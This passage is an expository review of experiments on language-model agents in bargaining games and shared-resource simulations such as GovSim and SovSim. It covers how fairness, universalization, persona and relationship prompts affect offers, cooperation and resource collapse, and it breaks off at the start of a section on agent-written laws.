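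Suppose the proposer in an ultimatum game offers 20 points out of 100. If the responder accepts, it gets 20 points but ends up 60 behind the proposer, so its satisfaction is 20 − 60α. If it refuses, both players get nothing and its satisfaction is 0. The responder therefore accepts only if 20 − 60α is at least 0, which means α is at most one third.

The same calculation gives the smallest share s that a responder with a given α will accept:

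s = α / (1 + 2α), or equally α = s / (1 − 2s).

A responder that accepts any offer of 10% or more has an α of 0.125. A minimum of 30% implies an α of 0.75, and a minimum of 40% implies an α of 2. The minimum approaches 50% as α grows but never reaches it, so no responder in this model refuses an equal split.

The model also predicts that a dictator will give half if its β is above 0.5 and nothing if its β is lower, because each point it gives away reduces its payoff by one and its lead by two. It never gives more than half, because that would reduce its payoff further and also put it behind.

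A social value orientation can imply the opposite choice for a responder. An agent at 45° should accept an offer of 20 out of 100 points, since accepting produces 100 in total and refusing produces none.

### What models do without a fairness instruction

Werner Güth and two colleagues published the first ultimatum game experiment in 1982. Later experiments have repeatedly found that people refuse low offers even though refusing costs them money. In 2023, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai simulated the game with a version of GPT-3, giving each simulated participant a different name, and got results similar to those from people.

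Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, ran the game on seven later models without names, and the results matched human behavior less closely than GPT-3's had. With no personality in the prompt, GPT-3.5 refused more often than people did at every offer above zero, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused less often. The other four, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, came closer to the human average but switched more abruptly from refusing to accepting as the offer rose. Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the difference from GPT-3 may be due to more extensive training on human feedback, or to the names having made the earlier simulation more varied.

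The dictator game is a simpler test of what a model offers, because no one can refuse. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave eight models $10 to divide with another participant. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, which newer ones have since replaced. The researchers ran each model ten times on each of ten neutral wordings of the task.

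Most of the models typically gave away half the money, whereas people in dictator experiments give away about 28% on average, according to Christoph Engel's 2011 review. When a model didn't split the money equally, it usually gave away more than half. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, which kept more than half more often than the others did. Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion cannot explain gifts of more than half, so that motive alone doesn't account for these results. The models may not have been giving anything up, either, because the sample prompt gives them no goal and no use for the money.

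Einwiller and colleagues then changed the system prompt. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, except for Mixtral. Longer prompts, taken from commercial chat products, could make a big difference although their purpose was to set up a general assistant. The prompt from DeepSeek's product made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini markedly more generous, and so did the one from Grok. Claude's prompt had little effect on any model. (The paper contradicts itself about Llama and DeepSeek, listing both among the models that shifted and elsewhere describing them as stable.)

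Measuring the effect of a fairness instruction therefore requires testing the same system prompt with and without it. Otherwise, unrelated text in the prompt could cause the measured effect. Small details of the task can also matter. For example, Gemini gave away far more when the money was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin".

### Fair and greedy agents in 2,700 games

Yadav and colleagues tested fairness more directly in an analysis revised in October 2026. In their five-round game over $10, the same agent made every offer, and both agents got nothing if the responder refused all five. They tested all nine pairings of greedy, fair and selfless agents on six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, under five reasoning conditions. They ran ten games for each combination.

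Fair proposers and fair responders reached a deal in every game, almost always immediately and with $5 each. Greedy proposers reached a deal with selfless responders in 95% of games and with greedy responders in 93.7%.

That last figure is surprising because the researchers expected a greedy proposer to open by claiming at least 70% and a greedy responder to accept no less than 60%. Two agents that held to those positions would never agree, so at least one abandoned its position in more than nine games out of ten. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes models too cooperative to act out greed fully, which is similar to the explanation for over-acceptance discussed earlier.

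The high agreement rate alone can't establish this, because both agents knew they would get nothing without a deal, and a purely selfish responder should accept even a tiny offer in the last round. The terms of the deals are better evidence, since greedy proposers settled for an average of 60–64% of the money, less than the standard for even their opening claim.

The published payouts also show who gained from a fair prompt. They are averaged over all six models and all reasoning conditions, and a failed game counts as zero.

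| Proposer | Responder | Games ending in a deal | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Fair | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Greedy | Fair | about 90% | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| Fair | Greedy | about 80% | $3.60 | $4.40 |
| Greedy | Greedy | about 94% | $5.50 | $3.90 |

Against greedy proposers, responders prompted to be fair earned about as much as those prompted to be greedy, and against fair proposers they earned more. Proposers prompted to be fair earned no more than greedy ones against fair responders, and about $1.90 less against greedy responders.

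Fair proposers also reached fewer deals with greedy responders than greedy proposers did, possibly because a fair proposer starts at $5 and has little room to move, so a greedy responder that holds out for a concession keeps refusing. A greedy proposer can open at $8 and come down to $5, which may look like a better result to the responder even though it gets the same amount. Nobody has tested this explanation on these games. An experiment could compare responses to the same final $5 offer after a series of concessions and after a series of identical offers.

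Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. When both agents were greedy and ran on a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the proposer took 71% to 88% of the money, and the responder usually accepted within the first two rounds. On GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, most greedy pairs haggled for several rounds and ended close to an even split.

Every agent in the study has a belief, even in the "vanilla" condition, which removes the reasoning instruction. The results therefore compare fair agents with greedy and selfless ones, and can't show how much a fair prompt changes a model's default. In the dictator game, the default offer was already about half.

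The prompts also give every proposer the goal of maximising its share of the money, which conflicts with the instructions to be fair or selfless. In a printed example, a selfless Llama 3.1 proposer tries to reconcile the two instructions and reasons its way to an even split, but then offers $2 and keeps $8. When selfless agents act less than selflessly, this goal is at least as plausible a cause as the model's training.

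### What newer models did

Yadav and colleagues ran a smaller test on four newer models, using only greedy and selfless proposers. The table shows the responder's average earnings against a greedy proposer, again counting no deal as zero. Each range covers two conditions of ten games, one with no reasoning instruction and one with an instruction to consider both sides' beliefs, desires and intentions.

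| | Fair responder | Greedy responder | Selfless responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $1.00–$1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4.90–$5.00 | $5.00–$5.10 | $1.50–$4.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | $5.00 | $5.20–$5.30 | $2.00–$4.20 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $2.60–$4.40 | $1.40–$2.70 | $2.20–$3.00 |

On the three larger models, a fair responder got about half from a greedy proposer, which was as much or nearly as much as a greedy responder got. A selfless responder did worse, and on Claude Opus 4.8 it gave up almost everything in the first round. At least in this game, "fair" is therefore a better instruction than "selfless" for someone who wants an agent to cooperate without losing much of its share.

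Claude Opus 4.8's opening offers in these games always met the 70% standard for greed, and its games against fair and greedy responders lasted 4.9 or 5 rounds on average. These scores suggest that Claude opened greedily, was refused repeatedly and settled for half at the deadline. Yadav and colleagues instead describe it as proposing a 50–50 split, and read the results as another failure to act greedily. But a selfish agent might also offer half after four refusals, so the even split is weak evidence of a cooperative nature. A single-round game would be a better test, because the proposer couldn't start high and retreat.

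More oddly, some responders refused generous offers. When both agents were selfless, ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had no reasoning instruction, the proposer offered all $10 in every round, and the responder refused until the fifth round, then accepted. Fair Claude responders also refused offers of the full $10 for more than three rounds on average before accepting. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder always accepts more than half, because refusing would make sense only if β were above 1. These agents seem to have treated equality as a rule even when breaking it would benefit them, though they abandoned it when the alternative was getting nothing.

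### A correction and a re-analysis

Yadav and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that greedy proposers came closer to human norms when they departed from greedy strategies, but they withdrew this finding in the October 2026 revision. Agents had chosen a label for each move from a list that included "propose greedily" and "propose fairly", and the analysis compared the labels. If no agent had used a label, the code gave it an average deviation of zero, the score for perfect behaviour, so unused strategies looked better than the ones agents had used.

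With those comparisons removed, strategies that fit the assigned belief did better in nearly every case, and agents picked them most of the time. Fair proposers opened with a move they labelled fair in 848 of 900 games, and greedy proposers opened with a greedy one in 896 of 899. Selfless proposers were less consistent, opening with a selfless move in 740 of 899. The agents could identify which strategies fit their beliefs, so any shortfall came from how far they took those strategies.

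The researchers also checked whether their main results depended on treating every game as independent. Ten games with the same model, beliefs and reasoning instruction often end almost identically, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated games would. To allow for this, the researchers re-analysed the data with a separate baseline for each of the 270 combinations.

Most of the effects of belief remained. Greedy proposers' opening offers were about 62 cents further from their standard than fair proposers' were from $5, and selfless proposers' were 58 cents further. Only one of the eight significant differences between reasoning methods remained significant, and it was small. Proposers that considered the other side's beliefs, desires and intentions opened 16 cents closer to the standard than those told to think step by step. Proposers with no reasoning instruction opened 14 cents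 closer than the step-by-step group, but that difference was no longer significant. In this game, instructions about values mattered much more than instructions about reasoning.

In another check, Yadav and colleagues used a looser standard, under which a fair proposer could claim anything from 30% to 70%. This could only reduce the fair proposers' deviations, yet in the published results they went from the best of the three groups to the worst. The revision doesn't resolve this discrepancy. Either the measure changed in some other way or an error remains. The standards are also rules of thumb based largely on research in Western countries, and ideas of a fair share vary between cultures.

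### Agreeable responders and unfair offers

The adjectives "kind" and "fair" pull a responder in different directions. Zakazov and colleagues gave responders a level from 1 to 9 of either agreeableness or openness, using strings of adjectives like those in the persona experiments. The responders then faced different offers from a $10 pot, with 50 runs for each combination. To separate the effect of personality from that of the offer, the researchers fitted the equation

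acceptance = effect of trait level + θ · offer + constant.

More agreeable responders generally accepted more offers, in line with Mehta's 2007 study of people. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, the agreeable persona acts like a lower α, making the agent more willing to take an unfair offer. An instruction to be fair should act like a higher α and make the agent less willing to take one.

In Mehta's study, more open people were more likely to accept unfair offers, but all seven models became more likely to refuse them when described as more open. Choosing a stronger adjective also doesn't reliably produce a particular acceptance limit. Except on GPT-4, moving one step up the scale sometimes reversed the general trend, so an agent described as "very" agreeable might accept less than one described as agreeable.

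### Prompting compared with changing the model's internal state

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with activation steering. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Steering changes those numbers directly, without changing the prompt.

They used two methods on Llama 3.3 70B. One relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the activations at one layer into 65,536 features, each with a readable label. The researchers increased the feature labelled "Altruistic and selfless behavior or intentions", then translated the result back into activations. The other method trains a probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in which activations differ between two kinds of case. Steering then adds a multiple of that direction:

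new activations = old activations + λ · direction,

where λ sets the strength and can be negative.

The model played only the responder, in a single-round game over 100 tokens. By default, it accepted offers of about 30 tokens or more. A persona that the paper variously calls altruistic, selfless and fairness-focused lowered this threshold to about 10. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, α fell from 0.75 to 0.125. A focus on fairness should have raised the threshold, so "altruistic" better describes the prompt's effect.

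Even that description is uncertain, because acceptance alone can't distinguish an altruist from a selfish responder. An altruist accepts 10 tokens because the proposer gets 90, while a selfish responder accepts them because 10 is more than nothing. A dictator game would easily separate the two.

Fan and colleagues got finer control from a longer prompt, which gave the model six worked examples with reasoning. By varying how many examples ended in acceptance, they moved the acceptance limit between roughly 10 and 40 tokens. With the probe, the limit ranged from about 30 to 60. At 60, the responder refuses an equal split, a refusal that no value of α can produce. They conclude that strong prompting is competitive with steering in this game, although steering gave much better control in their test of risk-taking.

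The probe may not have learned anything about altruism or fairness. In its training data, every accepted offer was labelled "high altruism" and every refused one "low altruism". The unmodified model accepts large offers and refuses small ones, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting the size of the offer. Pushing the activations in the probe's direction might then make the model treat an offer of 20 tokens as if it were 40. The worked examples have a similar weakness, because the model may have copied the acceptance rate in them.

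Prompts also have a practical advantage over steering, which needs access to the model's activations. People usually have that access for a model they can run themselves but not for one they use through a company's service.

### An identity, a reminder or a rule

The term "fairness instruction" covers prompts that could work quite differently. Three invented examples are "You are a fair person", "Remember to be fair to the other side" and "Offer exactly half, and refuse anything below 45%." With the first, the model has to work out how a fair person would behave. The second reminds the model of a consideration it may already have had, without giving it a persona. The third specifies what to offer and the least to accept, so the model doesn't have to decide what fairness means.

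Yadav and colleagues' prompt combines an identity with something close to a rule. It defines a fair person as "someone who is willing to share equally" and then tells the agent that it is fair. That definition may be why fair proposers so consistently offered $5, and "You are fair" alone might have produced more varied offers. The other experiments in this section don't separate the three forms either. Einwiller and colleagues changed general system prompts, Zakazov and colleagues changed personality traits, and Fan and colleagues' persona mixed fairness with altruism.

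A direct comparison would test the same model with each of the three prompts and with no prompt, in a single-round game with a fixed set of offers. If the identity and the reminder produced the same offers and limits as no prompt, the effect would probably come from the equal-split definition. The test should also include a case where an equal split isn't obviously fair, because following the rule would differ from thinking about fairness only in such a case.

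A rule is the easiest of the three to check, but it can be very strict. Refusing every offer below 45% corresponds to an α of 4.5, meaning the agent would give up 45 points to avoid being 10 behind. This may get the agent a larger share in a game with several rounds if the other side gives in, but in a single-round game against a proposer that offers 40, the agent's owner gets nothing instead of 40 points.

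### When half is the wrong share

An equal split is a natural standard in the ultimatum game because the players are in the same position. Neither earned the money, neither needs it more, and neither gets anything without a deal. Most real negotiations differ in at least one of these ways.

What each side could earn without a deal has the biggest effect on whether they reach one. Suppose two companies can earn 100 together, while alone the first could earn 40 and the second nothing, so the deal adds 60. If they split the 100 equally, the first company gains 10 and the second gains 50. If they split the added 60 equally, each gains 30, and they end up with 70 and 30. If the first company could earn 60 alone, a strict equal split of the 100 would prevent a deal because that company would get only 50, even though the deal would still add 40.

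A fair split can also depend on what each side contributed. If one partner puts in 80 and the other 20, and the project returns 150, an even split gives each partner 75. The one who put in 80 loses 5, and the one who put in 20 gains 55. Splitting the return in proportion to contributions would give them 120 and 30. Fairness can also depend on need. If a person living alone and a family of four each get half of 10 kilograms of rice, each family member has a quarter as much as the person living alone. Einwiller and colleagues used kilograms of rice and litres of water in some of their dictator games, but their sample prompt includes no information about what either side needed, so the results can't show whether a model would take need into account.

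When there are several goods, dividing each one equally can also be wasteful. In Albayaydh and Zhao's two-good task, splitting both goods evenly treats the agents equally, and so does giving each agent the good it prefers, but the second option gives each agent 50 more points.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula can account for different alternatives to a deal if x and y stand for each side's gain over having no deal. In the example of the two companies, the one that could earn 40 alone would then value an equal split of the 100 at 10 − 40α. If α were above 0.25, it would refuse half of the money because it dislikes inequality.

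An instruction could ask an agent to split the gain equally instead of the total, but the agent would need to know what the other side could get elsewhere. In a sale, that information is private and the other side has a reason to misstate it. If a seller's limit is 40 and a buyer's is 60, the equal-gain price is 50. A buyer that claims a limit of 50 makes 45 look like the equal-gain price, and a seller's agent that believes the claim will agree to it.

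## What stops agents from exhausting a shared resource?

In an ultimatum game, asking for too much can at worst cost both players a single sum of money. When several agents draw on a stock that regrows, taking too much today also destroys what everyone could have taken later.

Language-model agents often avoid exhausting a shared resource when the prompt includes the maximum amount they can safely take. Universalization, the best-known prompt for this problem, includes that number, so its large improvements may come more from arithmetic than from moral reasoning. Agents also tend to make a resource last longer when they can talk to each other, when the task looks like a chore rather than a harvest, and when no single agent can take everything that is left.

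### The fishing game

Most of the evidence comes from GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The software carries out the five choices at once and announces each agent's catch, and the agents then discuss the results. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. Otherwise, the game ends after twelve months. Under the printed rules, which omit this end date, each agent's goal is to maximise its long-run income.

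If the stock is h tons and the group catches x tons, the stock next month is 2(h − x), or 100 if that is smaller. To keep the stock from shrinking, the group can catch at most h/2, which is the sustainability threshold. With a full lake, the threshold is 50 tons, or 10 tons per agent.

Catching 12 tons each sounds only slightly greedier, but it empties the lake in the third month.

| Month | Stock at the start | Group's catch | Left in the lake | After doubling |
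|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent ends up with 32 tons, but would have caught 120 by taking 10 a month all year. Even 11 tons each per month would empty the lake in month four.

A purely selfish agent therefore has a good reason to hold back. If one agent takes 20 tons a month while the others take 10 each, the group again catches 60, the lake is empty in month three, and the greedy agent gets at most 60 tons. Taking more benefits that agent only if the others take less to compensate. If they cut their catches to 7 tons each, the lake survives, and the greedy agent finishes with 240 tons while each of the others has 84.

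Piatti and colleagues measure the results in several ways. The survival rate is the share of runs that last all twelve months, and total gain is the average catch per agent over the whole game. Efficiency compares the group's total catch with 600 tons, the amount from taking exactly 50 a month. Over-usage is the share of catches above the sustainable limit. Equality is

1 − Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2n · ΣRᵢ),

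where Rᵢ is agent i's total catch, n is the number of agents, and the sum at the top covers every ordered pair. It is 1 when everyone catches the same amount. In the example with one agent at 240 tons and four at 84, it is 0.78, which the published tables would show as 78.

### What the 2024 models did by default

The pasture and river versions of the game, in which shepherds graze flocks and factory owners pollute the water, have the same mathematics. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each version, with prompts intended to encourage neither cooperation nor greed. GPT-4o had the highest overall survival rate, with the resource lasting all twelve months in 53.3% of its runs.

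| | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Overall survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.7% |

No other model completed a run by default. Seven of them, including Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, never got past the first month in any version. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

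Discussion helps groups that get past the first month, but it can't stop a group from emptying the lake in that month, because the agents choose their first catch before they talk. Over-usage rose by 22% when Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four strongest models. When the agents could talk, they agreed in most conversations on a limit at or below the sustainable amount. They rarely threatened or punished each other, and a category covering punishment and excuses made up only about 1% of their messages.

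Many of the failures look like a lack of foresight. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without a group, no model chose a sustainable one more than 30% of the time. They also tested whether each model could calculate the sustainable threshold. Accuracy on this test accounted for 76% of the variation in survival time between models when they were told that everybody would take the same amount, and 82% when they had to judge for themselves how much the others would take. But stronger models tend to do better at both tasks, so these correlations don't show that being able to calculate the threshold made the fish last longer.

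### "What if everybody does that?"

Universalization has roots in Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy. In 2020, the psychologist Sydney Levine and her colleagues reported that people use it to judge behaviour in social dilemmas. An agent might think it should catch as many fish as possible, but if it imagines all five agents doing so, it can see that the lake would be empty within a month.

Piatti and colleagues added a one-sentence warning to each agent's memory, the list of notes it reads before acting. The warning describes what happens if everyone takes more than the sustainable amount, which the software recalculates every month. By the paper's definition, this amount would be 50 tons for a full lake. But the printed warnings for the pasture and the river use 10, one agent's share, so the fishing version presumably did too.

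With the sentence, groups lasted about 4 months longer on average. Total gain rose by 29 tons per agent, which is equivalent to a 24-percentage-point rise in efficiency because efficiency in this game is total gain divided by 120. These averages exclude two cases where groups already survived the full year without it.

The effect varied greatly between models and versions. The table shows average survival time, in months, before and after Piatti and colleagues added the sentence.

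| | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 12 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 → 12 | 1 → 10.4 | 1 → 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8 | 1 → 5.8 | 1 → 8.2 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12 | 3.2 → 12 | 3.6 → 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 6.6 → 12 | 9.2 → 12 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

Across the published results, the improvement averaged about 6 months in the fishery, 3.8 in the pasture and 3.1 in the pollution version. Llama-3-70B went from the worst possible result to the best in two versions and didn't improve in the third.

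*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* repeated the fishing experiment in 2025 with three runs per setting and added some newer models. By default, GPT-4o-mini groups took all the fish in the first month, with each agent taking 20 tons. With the extra sentence, they lasted all twelve months. Survival also rose from 1 month to 12 for GPT-3.5 and from 2 to 12 for both Llama-3 models, but stayed at 1 month for both Llama-2 models. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 already survived the full year without the sentence, so their survival time could not increase.

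The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about two small Qwen models. According to the tables, Qwen2.5-0.5B's runs went from lasting 1.3 months to 2.3, and Qwen2.5-7B's went from 1 month to 7.7, with one of its three runs lasting all year. According to the text, the smaller model improved more and the larger one got worse. Three runs are too few for a good estimate of a model like Qwen2.5-7B, whose results varied widely, but they are reasonable evidence for GPT-4o-mini, which went from failing every time to succeeding every time.

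### Moral question or arithmetic?

An agent could ignore the word "everyone" in the added sentence and catch 10 tons just because the sentence mentions that number. So the improvement alone doesn't show that universalization makes models more cooperative.

GPT-4o's results in the fishery are good evidence that the number matters. By default, GPT-4o groups survived but were too cautious, catching about 71 tons per agent over the year out of a possible 120. With the sentence, they caught 117. This increase is easier to explain by agents learning that the limit is 10 tons than by a reminder to think of others, which gives them no obvious reason to catch more fish. The replication found nearly the same rise, from 71 to 116. GPT-4o-mini's catches are further evidence. With the sentence, its agents caught 120 tons each with no over-usage in any run, which means they caught exactly 10 tons every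 month.

Telling agents the limit doesn't always stop them from exhausting the resource. Llama-3-70B agents who were told it still exhausted the pasture in the first month. The sentence giving the pasture limit is harder to follow than the fishing one because it mentions both flocks of sheep and hectares of grass, and the model may not have connected them. The Llama-2 models failed even with the simpler fishing sentence.

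Two further prompts would separate the explanations. One would give the number without asking the agent to imagine everybody acting alike:

- "The lake can replace 50 tons of fish this month."

The other would ask the question without giving the number:

- "Before you choose, consider what would happen if every fisherman caught as much as you plan to."

An experiment could compare four conditions: the number alone, the question alone, the original sentence and no sentence. If the number alone gave the full improvement, the moral framing would add nothing. If the question alone did, the models could already do the arithmetic and only needed to be prompted to do it. The question might also help strong models but not weak ones, which could miscalculate what would happen if everybody did the same. Piatti and colleagues and the replication compared only the original sentence with no sentence,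 so their results can't separate the effect of the number from that of the question.

The answer matters outside the simulation because a prompt can state the limit only if someone knows it. GovSim's software sets the rate at which the fish reproduce, but the managers of a real fishery have to estimate it, and a prompt with the wrong number could lead every agent to overfish by the same amount. A question that worked without stating the limit would be useful in many more situations.

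### The same mathematics as a chore

If agents failed only because they didn't calculate the threshold, they should do equally badly in any version with the same mathematics. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* tested this with a shared house where trash builds up. Each agent decides how much to clear away, which takes time and effort, and the house becomes unliveable if too much accumulates. This version kept the fishery's mathematical structure and did not include the universalization sentence.

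Eight of the eleven models kept the house liveable for twelve months in every run, but only three had done the same with the lake. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-2-13B both went from 1 month to 12 when only the story changed. Universalization hadn't helped Llama-2-13B at all.

The researchers suggest loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain, as an explanation. They also noticed that the agents in the house often discussed a cleaning rota, while the fishing agents never discussed taking turns. The models may have learned to do this from text about household chores.

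Another possible, more mundane explanation is that the agents pick large round numbers without calculating anything, which destroys a lake but may only make a house cleaner than necessary. GPT-4o-mini's efficiency in the house was only 67%, which is consistent with this explanation. An experimenter could test it by making excessive cleaning as dangerous as excessive fishing, for example by having the agents share a limited supply of a cleaning product.

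GPT-4o-mini sustained a shared resource in this version without the universalization sentence, so its failure in the lake scenario doesn't show that it can't or won't cooperate in general.

### When one agent is greedy

In the experiments so far, every agent had the same model and the same prompt. Piatti and colleagues also tested a group in which one agent didn't share the others' aims. Four GPT-4o agents played for three months, and then a fifth joined. Its prompt described a newcomer who wanted to expand a business, didn't care whether any fish remained and was willing to break the rules.

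| | Default | With the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Survival time, in months | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Total gain per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Equality | 94.4 | 71.7 |
| Over-usage | 10.8% | 15.7% |

The drop in survival, from eight runs in fifteen to five, is the weakest of these results and could easily be chance. The fall in equality is more convincing, and suggests that the newcomer took much more than the others. In one run that ended well, the newcomer caught a large amount on arrival, then cut back after the villagers talked to it.

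The experiment also gave the original four agents a persona that the default agents didn't have, describing them as locals who cared about the village and its people. That persona may have made the four easier to exploit or better at persuading the newcomer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of one greedy agent.

The fish stock survived all five fishing runs with a newcomer. The agents averaged 81 tons each, more than the 71 that GPT-4o groups caught by default. (The paper compares this with a default of 108.8, but that figure is for GPT-4-turbo.) The other agents had been cautious and left fish uncaught, so the newcomer could take extra without causing a collapse. In the pasture and pollution versions, where GPT-4o had less room for error, no group with a newcomer lasted the year.

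Agents can exhaust a shared resource without being instructed to act selfishly. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* mixed GPT-4o-mini agents, which overfish in the first month, with agents running on stronger models. A group of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent sustained the lake's fish stock for twelve months. With two GPT-4o-mini agents in the group, the average survival time fell to 6.3 months, and with three it fell to 1 month.

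The groups that survived did so because their agents talked to each other. In one exchange, a GPT-4o-mini agent had caught 20 tons. A DeepSeek agent replied that the lake couldn't recover if everybody did that and proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and the GPT-4o-mini agent agreed. Like the universalization sentence, this reply included both the idea of everybody acting alike and the correct number, so it is just as hard to tell which one persuaded the GPT-4o-mini agent.

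The stronger agents sometimes cut their catches below the sustainable amount to help the lake recover. This saves the group, but careful agents end up catching less because careless ones overfish. A group of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months, although a group made up entirely of GPT-4-turbo agents survives the full year. A model's success among copies of itself is therefore weak evidence that it can cope with a worse partner.

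### Friends and enemies

A prompt can also describe the relationships between agents. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave GovSim agents a list of scores for each pair in the group, where 1 meant a strongly positive relationship and −1 a strongly negative one. In separate tests, the scores described attitude (how much the two liked each other), trust (how far they believed each other) or influence (how readily they followed each other's suggestions). Every agent saw the whole list and was told to consider these relationships in all its decisions.

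Each condition was run five times on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. To allow comparison between conditions, the GovSim measures were combined into a single score out of 100. Survival time, survival rate and low over-usage each contribute a quarter of the score, and total gain and equality an eighth each.

In 10 of 12 comparisons, groups of three scored clearly higher with all-positive relationships than with all-negative ones. GPT-4.1 scored 80 to 82 points higher for all three kinds of relationship, nearly the whole scale. The other two comparisons, Qwen's for attitude and influence, were unclear. For influence, Qwen scored 21 points lower with positive relationships, though this could be chance.

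Hostility reliably did harm, as disagreeable personas did in bargaining, but friendliness only sometimes helped. A large gap between friends and enemies therefore doesn't mean that a friendly prompt is better than none. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with all-positive relationships as with no relationships specified. Llama improved in several cases, while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen sometimes improved and sometimes got worse.

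The arrangement of the relationships also mattered. When Llama agents had positive influence scores with only some of the others, the improvement was 41 points if the relationships formed a chain and 0.3 if they formed a tree. Both arrangements had four relationships, and all five agents could talk to each other in both. Some of this difference may be noise, since each condition had five runs, but the difference makes the effect of a friendly prompt hard to predict.

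Describing every relationship as neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons with groups of three, even though a neutral relationship gives an agent no information about whom to favour. Shen and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but an agent told to base its decisions on its relationships may take neutral ones as permission to ignore the others in its group. Tests of a friendly prompt should therefore use the original prompt as the baseline, because comparison with a neutral prompt can make the friendly one look better than it is.

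### Bosses and kings

The agents in GovSim all have the same rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studies agents with unequal rights in SovSim, a simulation based on a laboratory experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. After each round, the pool doubles, up to a maximum of $120. An agent can normally take up to $30 per round and earns $1 for every $3 it takes. Each agent also receives a quarter of whatever remains in the pool.

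In the version with equal power, all four agents choose at the same time. In the boss version, one agent chooses after seeing what the others took. In the king version, one agent also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and may lie about it. The table shows the share of five runs that lasted all twelve rounds, for six of the eleven models.

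| | Equal power | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five of these six models never failed when agents had equal power, but most groups collapsed under a king, often within one or two rounds. GPT-4o-mini kings took 96% of what the others had left.

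This was a mistake even from the king's own point of view. Suppose the pool is full and the other three agents take $15 each, leaving $75. A king that also takes $15 earns $5 from its own share and $15 from the remaining $60, for a total of $20. The pool then doubles back to $120, so the king can earn $20 every round, or $240 over the game. A king that takes the whole $75 earns $25 once and nothing afterwards. A selfish king does better to hold back until the last round and then take everything. In the runs Borah prints for GPT-4o and o3, the kings did roughly that, taking little in the early rounds and a large share in the final one.

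The groups collapsed even though their models could work out a safe amount. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in every question of a separate test, yet it emptied the pool in the first round as king. When asked to compare taking the maximum immediately with a more profitable long-term plan, every model chose the long-term plan in at least 92% of questions. These results suggest that supplying the right number isn't enough, because a model may be able to calculate the limit when asked and still not use it when it can take more.

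GPT-4o-mini lasted all twelve rounds of SovSim when agents had equal power, but only one month in GovSim's fishery. SovSim rewards agents for what they leave in the pool and limits each catch to a quarter of a full pool. Its agents also can't talk, so their success with equal power is more striking, and the weaker agents can't complain about a king. The games are too different for a direct comparison, but GPT-4o-mini's results show that a model's record in one is a poor guide to its record in the other.

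### Laws that agents write themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let GovSim agents make rules for their shared fishery, as people who share one often do. After each harvest, the agents could propose laws, written as short computer programs, that capped catches, imposed fines, moved savings between agents or expelled a member. The software tested each law and showed the agents its effects before they voted. A law that won a majority applied automatically in later rounds.

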